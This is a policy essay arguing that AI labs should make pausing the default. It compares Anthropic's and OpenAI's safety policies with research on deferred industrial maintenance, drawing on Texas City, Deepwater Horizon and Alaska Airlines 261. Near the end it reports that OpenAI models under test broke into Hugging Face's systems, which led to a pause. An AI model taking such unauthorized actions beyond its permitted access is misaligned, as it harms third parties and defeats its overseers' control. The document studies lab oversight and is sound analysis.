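# Making a pause the default in AI development, so that going on needs a signature

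## What a default pause is, and what AI labs have promised

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Since 2023, several labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published policies that set capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a lab has said it needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that keep a model's risk down: security against theft, monitoring, limits on use, and alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as its makers intend.

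A lab can pause if a model reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready. Pause here means a temporary stop to a training run, to a model's use inside the company, or to its release or continued sale. Pausing costs money immediately, while the harm it is meant to prevent might never happen. Refineries, airlines and oil rigs face the same problem with scheduled maintenance, which also means stopping equipment that is running well. One remedy is a default pause, in which work stops when a stated condition is met, without anyone having to decide, and continues only if a named person authorises it.

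### One launch under two rules

Suppose a lab plans to launch a model on a Tuesday. On the Thursday before, the team that tests for dangerous abilities gets its results on hacking. The model solved most of the tasks that the lab treats as signs that a model has reached its cybersecurity threshold, but failed a few. Two long tests are still running. Another team has spent three of a planned ten days attacking the filter it built to block harmful requests. The launch team has already booked computing capacity and told large customers the date.

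Suppose that at this lab a launch goes ahead unless someone objects. Whoever is worried, probably the head of testing, then has to act. She has to persuade the executive who owns the launch date that the model is dangerous, using half-finished results, while colleagues can correctly point out that nothing so far proves the model has crossed the threshold. If she succeeds and the model later turns out to be harmless, people will remember the delay. If she is ill on Friday, or decides that the evidence is too weak to justify objecting, the model ships on Tuesday without anyone at the company having judged it safe.

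Under a default pause, the same lab stops a launch if the tests cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, and restarts it only when a named executive signs a statement that the safeguards are good enough. The test results are the same, but the person who has to act is now the head of the launch team, who wants to launch on time. He has to get the long tests finished and the filter properly attacked, or else persuade the executive to sign with less evidence. He also has the burden of proving that the model is safe enough to ship, so an inconclusive test counts against him. If nobody acts, the model does not launch on Tuesday.

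The two rules should give the same answer when the evidence is clear. They give different answers when tests are unfinished or ambiguous, or when the people who ought to speak up are busy, and there is some reason to think that this is becoming normal. Anthropic (2026), in its running notes on its safety policy, reported in February that it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out one of its thresholds with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

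A default pause will delay some models that were harmless all along. It is not a ban, since development can continue if the executive signs. The signature is ordinary authorisation if the safeguards have met the standard, and an override if they have not. An override is a recorded decision to go on although the rule calls for a stop.

If a pause starts "when a stated condition comes true", but a person must first declare that the model has reached the threshold, then work continues whenever nobody makes that declaration. The lab still has the old rule, under which work goes on unless someone acts to stop it. The same is true if work can continue after a test crashes or a monitor goes offline. To count as a default pause, the system must be what engineers call fail-closed, meaning that a fault in the stopping system itself stops the work.

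### Four things a lab can stop

Pausing a training run leaves expensive chips idle or moves them to less valuable jobs, and it delays every later model that would have built on the result. Most of the work already done is kept, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and can restart from the last one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from bringing the company's research systems up to a new security standard, but gives no figure.

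Customers can't see a pause in internal use, but the lab's own staff, including safety researchers, lose their best tool for writing code and running experiments. OpenAI seems to have run into this problem. When it moved paused work into more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment work first.

Withholding a release costs sales and may let a rival reach the market first. It does nothing about dangers that arise before release, because the model still exists, employees may be using it, and someone could steal it.

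Withdrawing a model already on sale is probably the most painful of the four, because products that customers have built on it stop working. The lab also breaks promises to people outside the company, some of whom may be using the model to defend against the harm in question. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot withdraw it, because anyone may have a copy.

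OpenAI paused training, restricted internal use and delayed a release during the summer of 2026, so at least those three measures are more than theoretical. Withdrawal is covered in much less detail. If OpenAI finds that a model's safeguards are not working as expected, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits it to validating the information and reviewing whether the safeguards suffice, but not to taking the model down.

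### Some terms from maintenance

Crews do preventive maintenance on a schedule, or after a set amount of use, before anything has broken. Nobody needs persuading to fix a pump that has broken and stopped production, but a pump due for inspection is still running, so there is always a case for leaving it until next month. A lab's pause is easy to put off for the same reason, because the model that has just crossed a threshold is working very well.

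Deferral means postponing a maintenance task, an inspection or a pause past when it was due. The backlog is all the safety work that is overdue. Some overdue work matters more than the rest, so operators single out safety-critical equipment, such as relief valves, gas detectors and fire pumps. This is equipment whose failure could cause a major accident, or whose job is to prevent or limit one. Many of these items sit idle until an emergency, and a broken gas detector looks much like a working one until somebody tests it. An AI lab's nearest equivalents are its capability tests, monitoring, misuse filters and security controls.

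Labs already have small deferrals. In a review of the first year under its policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of capability tests three days after the three-month deadline. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. That may well have been right, and maintenance managers also lengthen intervals for good reasons. But a test at month five, which would have been overdue under the old policy, was on time under the new one, so anyone judging a lab by its number of deferrals also needs to know whether its deadlines have changed.

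### What the labs promised, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The UK government soon took up the idea, listing readiness to pause among the practices it wanted from AI developers in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, guidance written around the Bletchley Park summit that autumn. OpenAI followed with a beta Preparedness Framework, which is dated December 18, 2023 in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. The framework also limited development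 or deployment according to a model's level of risk.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) affirmed that it remained committed to fulfilling these promises. By then, promises to halt had become a standard part of AI companies' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the elements these policies share.

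The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. This was meant to shift the burden of proof, so that unclear evidence would count against going on. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still includes the promise itself, opening with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

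On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced all this with version 3.0 and removed the unconditional promise. It argued that a lab pausing alone while rivals continued could leave the world less safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to commit to the industry-wide part on its own. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern only "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model meets that description if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research.

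- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

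Both promises depend on evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgement. So when the evidence is unclear, the written rule lets work continue, which is the opposite of a default pause. Anthropic has since added a line clarifying that it can pause whenever it sees fit, but a company with no policy has the same freedom.

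Anthropic still requires some signatures. Every three to six months, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer must approve a risk report and decide what it means for development and deployment. If the case for continuing relies heavily on marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what rival models already impose), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the directors, must also approve the report. But Anthropic has not tied these reports to individual releases, and a late report does not trigger a pause.

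OpenAI's current framework, as written, is closer to a default pause. Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, has two kinds of threshold, High and Critical. A model that reaches High may not go to customers until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical covers unprecedented dangers. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

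The weak point is the step before the halt, when the advisory group uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. If the model's scores on the automated tests stay below the marks set in advance, the group may conclude that no further action is needed. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is sensible management but also discourages the group from recommending a halt.

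In practice OpenAI has at least once applied a stricter reading and acted without waiting for proof of Critical ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company had slowed work on Astra, then an unreleased model, because it "cannot rule out" that ability. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the first model to reach the Critical threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it did not announce that it would change the text until August 2026.

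The replacement may come nearer to a true default pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework, so the April 2025 text still stands.

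At both companies, the executives who make the final decision to go on also answer for products and revenue, although Anthropic's board and trust must agree in some cases. Older industries have had longer to work on this conflict of interest, and three of their designs look useful for a lab. A default-off schedule is permission to operate that expires at a set date or condition unless someone renews it, so forgetting to renew it leads to a stop. Independent sign-off is approval by someone whose pay, promotion and reporting line do not depend on production. Redundancy is spare capacity that lets one unit stop while another does its work, which makes a stop less disruptive and so easier to accept.

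## Why scheduled maintenance is deferred under production pressure

Few refinery managers think maintenance is a waste of money, and one who puts off an overhaul usually means to do it later. There is often a decent reason to wait, such as a big order that has to go out or a plant shutdown already due in the spring. Yet managers keep postponing the work, even at firms that lose money as a result.

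Repenning and Sterman (2001) based their explanation in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil. They blame delayed consequences more than lazy crews or foolish managers. Skipping maintenance helps immediately but hurts months later, when people have other explanations for what went wrong.

### How skipped maintenance comes back as breakdowns

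A plant's output depends on how many hours people work and how much they produce per hour. Repenning and Sterman call output per hour the plant's capability, which depends on the state of the machines and the skill of the crew. Maintenance and training slowly raise it, and wear slowly lowers it.

1. Managers press for more output. People skip breaks and work overtime, which helps until there are no more hours to find.
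2. Crews then take time from maintenance. A machine due for servicing stays on line, so output rises at once and maintenance costs fall.
3. For a while nothing goes wrong. Repenning and Sterman call this the "grace period".
4. Wear builds up and machines start to break. Mechanics leave their planned work to repair them.
5. With fewer mechanics on prevention, more machines break. The plant falls further behind, and operators become even less willing to release a running machine for servicing.

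By this point the plant has lower output and higher costs than when the cycle began, and the pressure that set off the cycle has grown. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. To get out, the plant has to keep repairing breakdowns while also stopping working machines for planned maintenance, so costs rise and output drops for some months before either improves.

Repenning and Sterman think managers rarely notice all this and change course, and they give an example of why. A manager decides that the crew is slacking and demands the equivalent of six more hours of work per person each week. The crew finds two of those hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the output and concludes that pressure produced six hours of extra effort, three times the true figure. When breakdowns increase months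 later, the manager is likely to conclude that the crew is slacking again.

Workers often help to hide the problem, since few people want to tell a boss that they hit the target by skipping something. Promotion makes it worse, because firms tend to reward people who rescue a failing project or get a dead production line running. Someone whose pump never failed has no visible achievement to show. A car company engineer made this complaint, and the article takes its title from the engineer's words.

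DuPont, the chemicals company, found evidence of the trap in 1991, when it compared its maintenance with that of the best firms in its industry. It was spending 10–30% more per dollar of plant value, but its uptime, the share of time that plants are running, was 10–15% lower, and its mechanics worked more overtime. Repenning and Sterman describe how cost cuts like those that followed the 1973 oil crisis could put a chemicals firm in this state. A maintenance manager with a smaller budget still has to fix whatever breaks, so the cuts fall on prevention.

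A DuPont team led by Winston Ledet, an experienced manager, built a computer model of the problem. *The Manufacturing Game*, a paper on this work, recounts that the team found earlier models that assumed an average time between failures, but none that explained what made failures more or less frequent. *Playing the Maintenance Game*, by Carroll, Sterman and Marcus, uses the DuPont case as an example of how managers' mental models drive what organisations do.

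Ledet's team turned the model into a role-playing game in which staff ran a plant with frequent breakdowns. People playing operations managers often refused to stop equipment for planned maintenance, just as they did at work. By the end of 1992, about 1,200 people had attended the workshop. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. The participating plants may have had keener managers to begin with, so the game probably didn't cause the whole difference.

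A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, took up the same programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, as the model had predicted, and the managers kept the programme going because they had already seen this happen in the game. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop a waste of butane that had been costing $1.5 million a year, a problem its members had known how to fix for eight years.

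People involved in the programme helped to tell these success stories, and Repenning and Sterman say such successes were exceptions among the firms they studied. Even DuPont's gains proved fragile. Company-wide cost cutting took people away from the effort, and Ledet retired early.

### A five-day overhaul

The capability trap eventually becomes visible because neglected pumps break, but rare accidents are harder to learn from. Suppose a hypothetical plant loses $1 million of output for each day it is shut and needs a five-day overhaul. In each month the overhaul is overdue, there is an extra 0.2% chance of an accident that would cost the firm $2 billion.

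If the manager puts off the overhaul for one quarter, the chance of avoiding that accident is 0.998³, or about 99.4%. The remaining 0.6% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of about $12 million.

The firm gains less from deferring the overhaul than it seems, because it still has to do the work later. Its only gain is three months' use of $5 million, worth about $100,000 at 8% annual interest. But this quarter's accounts look $5 million better than they would have with the plant shut, and the manager's bonus may well depend on them. In about 99.4% of cases, the manager sees only that saving.

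The manager can use the same reasoning to defer the overhaul again next quarter, and can now point to a quarter without an accident. After eight quarters, the chance of an accident having happened is 1 − 0.998²⁴, or about 4.7%, and the expected loss has reached roughly $94 million. A manager who changes jobs then still has a 95% chance of leaving with a clean record. A plant that never did the overhaul would run for an average of 500 months before the accident, or nearly 42 years, which is longer than almost anyone works in one place.

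It follows that nobody can learn the 0.2% from watching one plant. If the true figure were 0.05%, a quarter's delay would cost about $3 million in expectation rather than $12 million, and two years at the plant would almost certainly look the same either way. (The example is also kinder than real life in one respect. It keeps the monthly risk constant, while a worn part probably gets more dangerous the longer it waits.)

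Suppose the firm is worth $500 million. Its owners can't lose more than that, so delaying the overhaul by a quarter costs them about $3 million in expectation. The rest of the damage falls on workers, neighbours and others. A financially weak firm therefore has less reason to do the overhaul than a strong one, although the accident would be just as bad.

### Drift towards an edge that nobody can see

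The manager in the example makes one decision about one overhaul, but in a real plant dozens of people make small economies without knowing about each other's. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured an organisation as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, more work than the staff can bear, and accidents. Management pushes the organisation away from bankruptcy, and staff move it away from overwork by looking for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to push it towards an accident. People notice when money is short or the work is too much, but they often can't see the boundary where accidents begin until somebody crosses it.

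Several layers of protection can make this edge harder to see. A hazardous plant might have an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve, any one of which can stop an accident. If the alarm fails, production continues and people may not notice. Whether the operators can safely ignore the alarm depends on whether another department has maintained the relief valve, and they may have no way of knowing. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to deteriorate systematically under cost pressure.

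One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's stability, cargo, passenger numbers, berths and timetable all helped cause the accident. People in different departments and companies had made these decisions at different times, each trying to run their own part of the business efficiently.

This problem differs from the one at DuPont. A neglected pump eventually breaks and stops production, even if managers then blame the wrong people, but a neglected relief valve doesn't affect production until the day the plant needs it. The equipment that prevents major accidents is therefore likely to be the easiest to neglect, and a firm can have excellent uptime while its safety equipment decays.

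Rasmussen doubted two common remedies, safety campaigns and wider safety margins. Campaigns work only while someone keeps pushing against the cost pressure, and people tend to adapt to wider margins and use them up. Rasmussen preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible, so that people know how close they are to it, and thought that working near a known limit might be safer than relying on a large margin that shrinks unnoticed.

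It is hard to say how far to trust this picture. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later simulation study, reproduced the drift, but the simulation was built to do so, so its success mainly suggests that the idea is coherent. Rasmussen's own evidence came largely from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, and investigators work backwards from a known result.

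### Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and Alaska Airlines 261

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a unit after a maintenance shutdown and overfilled a 170-foot tower. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found in its 2007 final report that supervisors had started the unit although staff had reported faults in the tower's level indicator, its sight glass and a pressure control valve. Supervisors knew the indicator needed repair but judged that there was not enough time to do it during the shutdown. When technicians began testing the critical alarms, a supervisor told them that the unit was starting up and there was no time for more checks, then initialled the form to show that the checks were complete. Shortly before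 the explosion, the indicator showed about 8 feet of liquid and falling, when the real level was about 158 feet.

The plant was already shut for maintenance, and people still skipped the safety work to restart on time. The CSB found that the pressure also came from well above the supervisors. BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% after its merger with Amoco in the late 1990s, and it asked for another 25% for 2005, when much of the Texas City plant was in disrepair. BP had owned the Lima refinery, one of the best-known examples of escaping the capability trap, but sold it in 1998.

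Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people. Its last safeguard was a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed meant to seal the well in an emergency. Industry guidance and the manufacturer called for the device to be taken apart and fully inspected every three to five years. US investigators found that Transocean, the rig's owner, had not had key parts of it recertified since 2000.

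Transocean's policy was to service the blowout preventer according to its condition, which it considered better than taking it apart on a fixed schedule. The policy also avoided a long interruption while BP was paying roughly half a million dollars a day to hire the rig. BP knew about the problem. In September 2009, its auditors had listed 390 overdue maintenance jobs, amounting to 3,545 hours of work, and noted that parts of the blowout preventer were well past their recertification date. The federal regulator had not made either company do the inspection.

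The overdue inspection does not by itself explain the disaster, because a newly serviced blowout preventer might have failed too. Forensic tests found that the drill pipe had buckled inside the device, where the blades could not cut and seal it properly. However, the CSB also found two wiring errors and two failed batteries in the controls, as one would expect in equipment that does nothing visible on an ordinary day.

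Alaska Airlines Flight 261 is the clearest of the three cases, and no maintenance was officially overdue. The aircraft, an MD-83, crashed off California on January 31, 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that insufficient grease had caused the threads to wear away in a nut on the jackscrew, a long screw that sets the angle of the horizontal tail.

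In 1987 the airline greased this part every 500 flight hours. It then lengthened the interval to 1,000 hours, then 1,200, then 1,600. In 1996 it replaced the flight-hour limit with an interval of eight months, or about 2,550 flight hours at the rate it was flying. It also lengthened the interval between checks for wear in the nut, from about 5,000 flight hours in the 1980s to about 9,550. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted these changes. The NTSB concluded that the airline had lacked adequate technical data to show that the longer intervals were safe, and named the extensions and the FAA's approval of them as contributing factors.

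Each longer interval probably looked reasonable to the airline, since the previous one had produced no crash. But with longer intervals, a single missed or careless greasing mattered much more. In September 1997 a mechanic measured the wear at exactly the permitted limit and called for a new nut. Colleagues on a later shift measured again, got a lower figure, and returned the aircraft to service. They worked for the airline, just as Boeing's delegated inspectors work for Boeing. The next check was due in March 2000, two months after the crash.

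### How common is this?

Investigators nearly always find overdue maintenance after a serious plant accident, but they might find just as much at a plant that has never had one. Rasmussen made a related point about human error. Because people routinely break formal rules to get their work done, it is easy to find someone who broke one after an accident. Three disasters can show how deferral happens, but not how common it is or how much it raises the risk.

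Inspections are a better guide than accident reports to how common this problem is, because they also cover plants that have not had accidents. Between 2004 and 2007, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspected nearly 100 offshore oil and gas installations, about 40% of the British total, in its KP3 programme. Its 2007 report found that companies varied widely in how well they maintained safety-critical equipment. Managers often did not understand the state of their own plant, partly because companies had complicated ways of recording which equipment was overdue or defective. The HSE also criticised senior managers for making too little use of the maintenance information they had. It seems to have been common offshore for managers not to see how close they were to what Rasmussen described as the edge of safe operation.

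Economists have tried to measure the effect of financial pressure more directly. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether an airline's profits in one year predicted its accidents in the next. The one-year lag matters because an accident can itself cause losses. In the model, expected accidents equalled departures multiplied by an accident rate that could vary with profit, flight length, experience and other conditions.

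An increase of 7.6 percentage points in operating margin was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is rather imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because some airlines have managers who are better at both profit and safety.

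Rose found the link mainly among smaller airlines, with no clear effect on accidents at large ones. Large carriers might find it easier to borrow through a bad year, or the FAA might watch them more closely and leave them less room to economise. The data could not show which explanation was right. The distinction matters for applying the result, since the first explanation would mean that rich firms are safer and the second that closely supervised firms are.

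According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, a later study by a researcher named Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its profitability goal. On this account, airlines are most at risk when they are close to their target and a small saving could be enough to reach it.

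Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found something similar when they compared injuries at firms that met or just beat stock analysts' earnings forecasts with injuries at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Investors can punish a narrow miss severely. eBay's shares once fell 22% after it missed a forecast by a single cent (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, 2017).

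A study of US workplace data for 2002–2011, described by OHS Insider, found that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that had barely met the forecast, compared with about one in 27 at other firms, a difference of roughly 12%. The firms with more injuries had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which a manager can reduce without immediately losing sales. This fits the overhaul example quite well, because a manager who will miss the target by a wide margin gains little from skipping maintenance, and one who has already beaten it doesn't need to.

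Debt also seems to affect safety. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records to company accounts for 43,721 yearly observations of workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets (about 22 percentage points), injuries the following year were 5.6% higher relative to the average, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Future debt did not predict current injuries, which is some evidence that the injuries were not causing the debt.

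Some other factor might also lead a firm both to borrow more and to have more injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed how much cash firms had without directly changing how dangerous their work was. They used a 2004 tax break on foreign profits; the 2007–08 credit crisis, which hit firms whose loans happened to be falling due; and swings in oil prices, which changed the cash available to oil producers' other businesses. Across these tests, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by about 8–12%. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms. But the same hidden factor would have had to affect all three tests to explain the results, which seems unlikely.

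Lenders can apply this pressure directly. When a firm breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain more say over how it spends money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety gets worse after such breaches, and attributes this to the cost cutting that creditors push for.

These studies are decent evidence that financial pressure makes work more dangerous, mostly by around 5–12%. They are weaker evidence about explosions, because most workplace injuries are things like sprains, falls and cuts, and the habits that prevent them are different from those that keep a relief valve working. The CSB found that BP had relied on the Texas City refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety, and that this gave a misleading picture of the risk of a major accident.

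### Nuclear plants that did no worse for profit

Commercial pressure does not always lead to neglect, since the sale of American nuclear plants does not appear to have made them more dangerous. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had been able to recover their costs through regulated prices. The new owners depended on what they could earn in the market, and some policymakers feared that they would cut spending on safety.

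*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't, so that industry-wide improvements would not distort the result. Safety improved after the sales and, according to Hausman's summary of the work, the improvement appears in unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the same sales also raised generation by 10 percentage points.

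Hausman's explanation is that these owners had a lot to lose from an outage. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so once built, it earns a large profit every day it runs. If neglect leads to a long shutdown, the owner loses that profit and must also pay for repairs. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to prevent shutdowns.

In the invented overhaul example, suppose that each overdue quarter also carries a 10% chance of a breakdown that shuts the plant for 60 days. At $1 million a day, the breakdown would cost $60 million, so the expected cost of waiting is $6 million a quarter. Even a manager who ignores the $2 billion accident and cares only about output now loses, on average, by putting off a $5 million overhaul. The breakdown would also happen about once in every ten overdue quarters, often enough for people at the plant to remember the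 last one. Higher daily profits make the overhaul more expensive, but they raise the cost of the breakdown by the same proportion, and the breakdown lasts twelve times as long.

A regulator can give owners an incentive to maintain equipment that sits idle until an emergency. A plant can keep running with a broken relief valve, but an inspector who finds the fault can stop production. Hausman thinks the result depends heavily on the US having a strong nuclear regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. With weaker regulation, the same owners might have behaved differently.

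Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the size of the improvement. They re-examined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected what they saw as errors in method. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The claim that the sales made reactors safer is therefore in some doubt, but Lei and Tsai did not report the decline in safety that critics of the sales had predicted.

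Nobody can directly measure the chance of a meltdown, which is what people fear most, so Hausman has to assume that it moves in the same direction as the events in the data. An unplanned shutdown costs the owner money, so a profit-seeking owner would try to prevent it. But a company's liability for a catastrophe is limited, which makes its own interest in preventing one too weak, as with the $500 million firm.

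Even so, Hausman's result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that profit crowds out safety. The Texas City supervisors and the reactor owners were all under pressure to produce, but they differed in how soon and how surely neglect would reduce their output. Hausman also warns that the incentive may vanish at a plant close to permanent closure, since its owner has few future profits to protect. Even a strong regulator can give way. In 2001, the operator of Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor with a corroding lid, won a delay to an inspection.

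## Checking whether AI labs face the same pressure

Rose had thirty years of accident records for airlines, but nobody has comparable records for AI labs. Outsiders learn about commercial pressure inside the labs from journalists who talked to staff, from changes the labs made to their own rules, and from cases where a lab stopped work or explained why it hadn't.

### Shorter tests and looser rules in 2024 and 2025

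In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressed to test GPT-4o, which launched that May, in about a week. One complaint was that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now had days for checks that had once taken months. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had six months, and one of them told the paper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

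OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That may well be true, and faster testing isn't necessarily worse. But an automated test can only measure abilities someone has already thought to test, and the GPT-4 tester was describing abilities that people needed time to find. Both reports rely on a few people, mostly unnamed, and neither links shortened testing to actual harm. They are decent evidence that OpenAI shortened testing to meet launch dates, but much weaker evidence that this made a particular model dangerous.

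Within a week of the second report, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) described criticism of a line that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even so, a rival's release would not make OpenAI's model less dangerous. A refinery would struggle to defend a rule that let it inspect its relief valves less often because a competitor had stopped inspecting its own. However, when Astra reached the Critical threshold in 2026, OpenAI added safeguards.

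Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025. It narrowed the range of insiders that the company's stronger security standard had to protect against, leaving out many staff with access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

Loosening this safeguard looks a little like Alaska Airlines lengthening its greasing interval, after which nothing was officially overdue. Anyone who checked Opus 4 against the policy on launch day would have used the easier version. However, it is very hard to protect a model from the engineers who run it, so the narrower rule may have been more realistic. In the same month, Anthropic also applied the stronger standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed it.

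### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appears to have lost their job. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before its initial public offering.

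OpenAI disputed this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides seem to agree that different people are responsible for different risks, but to disagree about whether those people still make up a team.

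It is hard to conclude much about commercial pressure from this. The new arrangement might put specialists closer to the people building the models. It might also mean that no single team sees the whole picture, which was Constantin's concern and contributed to the sinking of the ferry at Zeebrugge. Much depends on whether Jain sees every result and can delay a launch. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that several senior safety staff also left around this time, including Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems. Axios gave no reasons for the departures, and there could be many.

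### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 pauses are the best evidence on the other side, because they stopped work that the company badly wanted to continue.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then decided job by job what else could resume. It did not say how long the stop lasted overall or what it cost. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimated the computing used to investigate the break-in had probably cost $4–15 million.

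On the night of August 6, after several days of test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The next day, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

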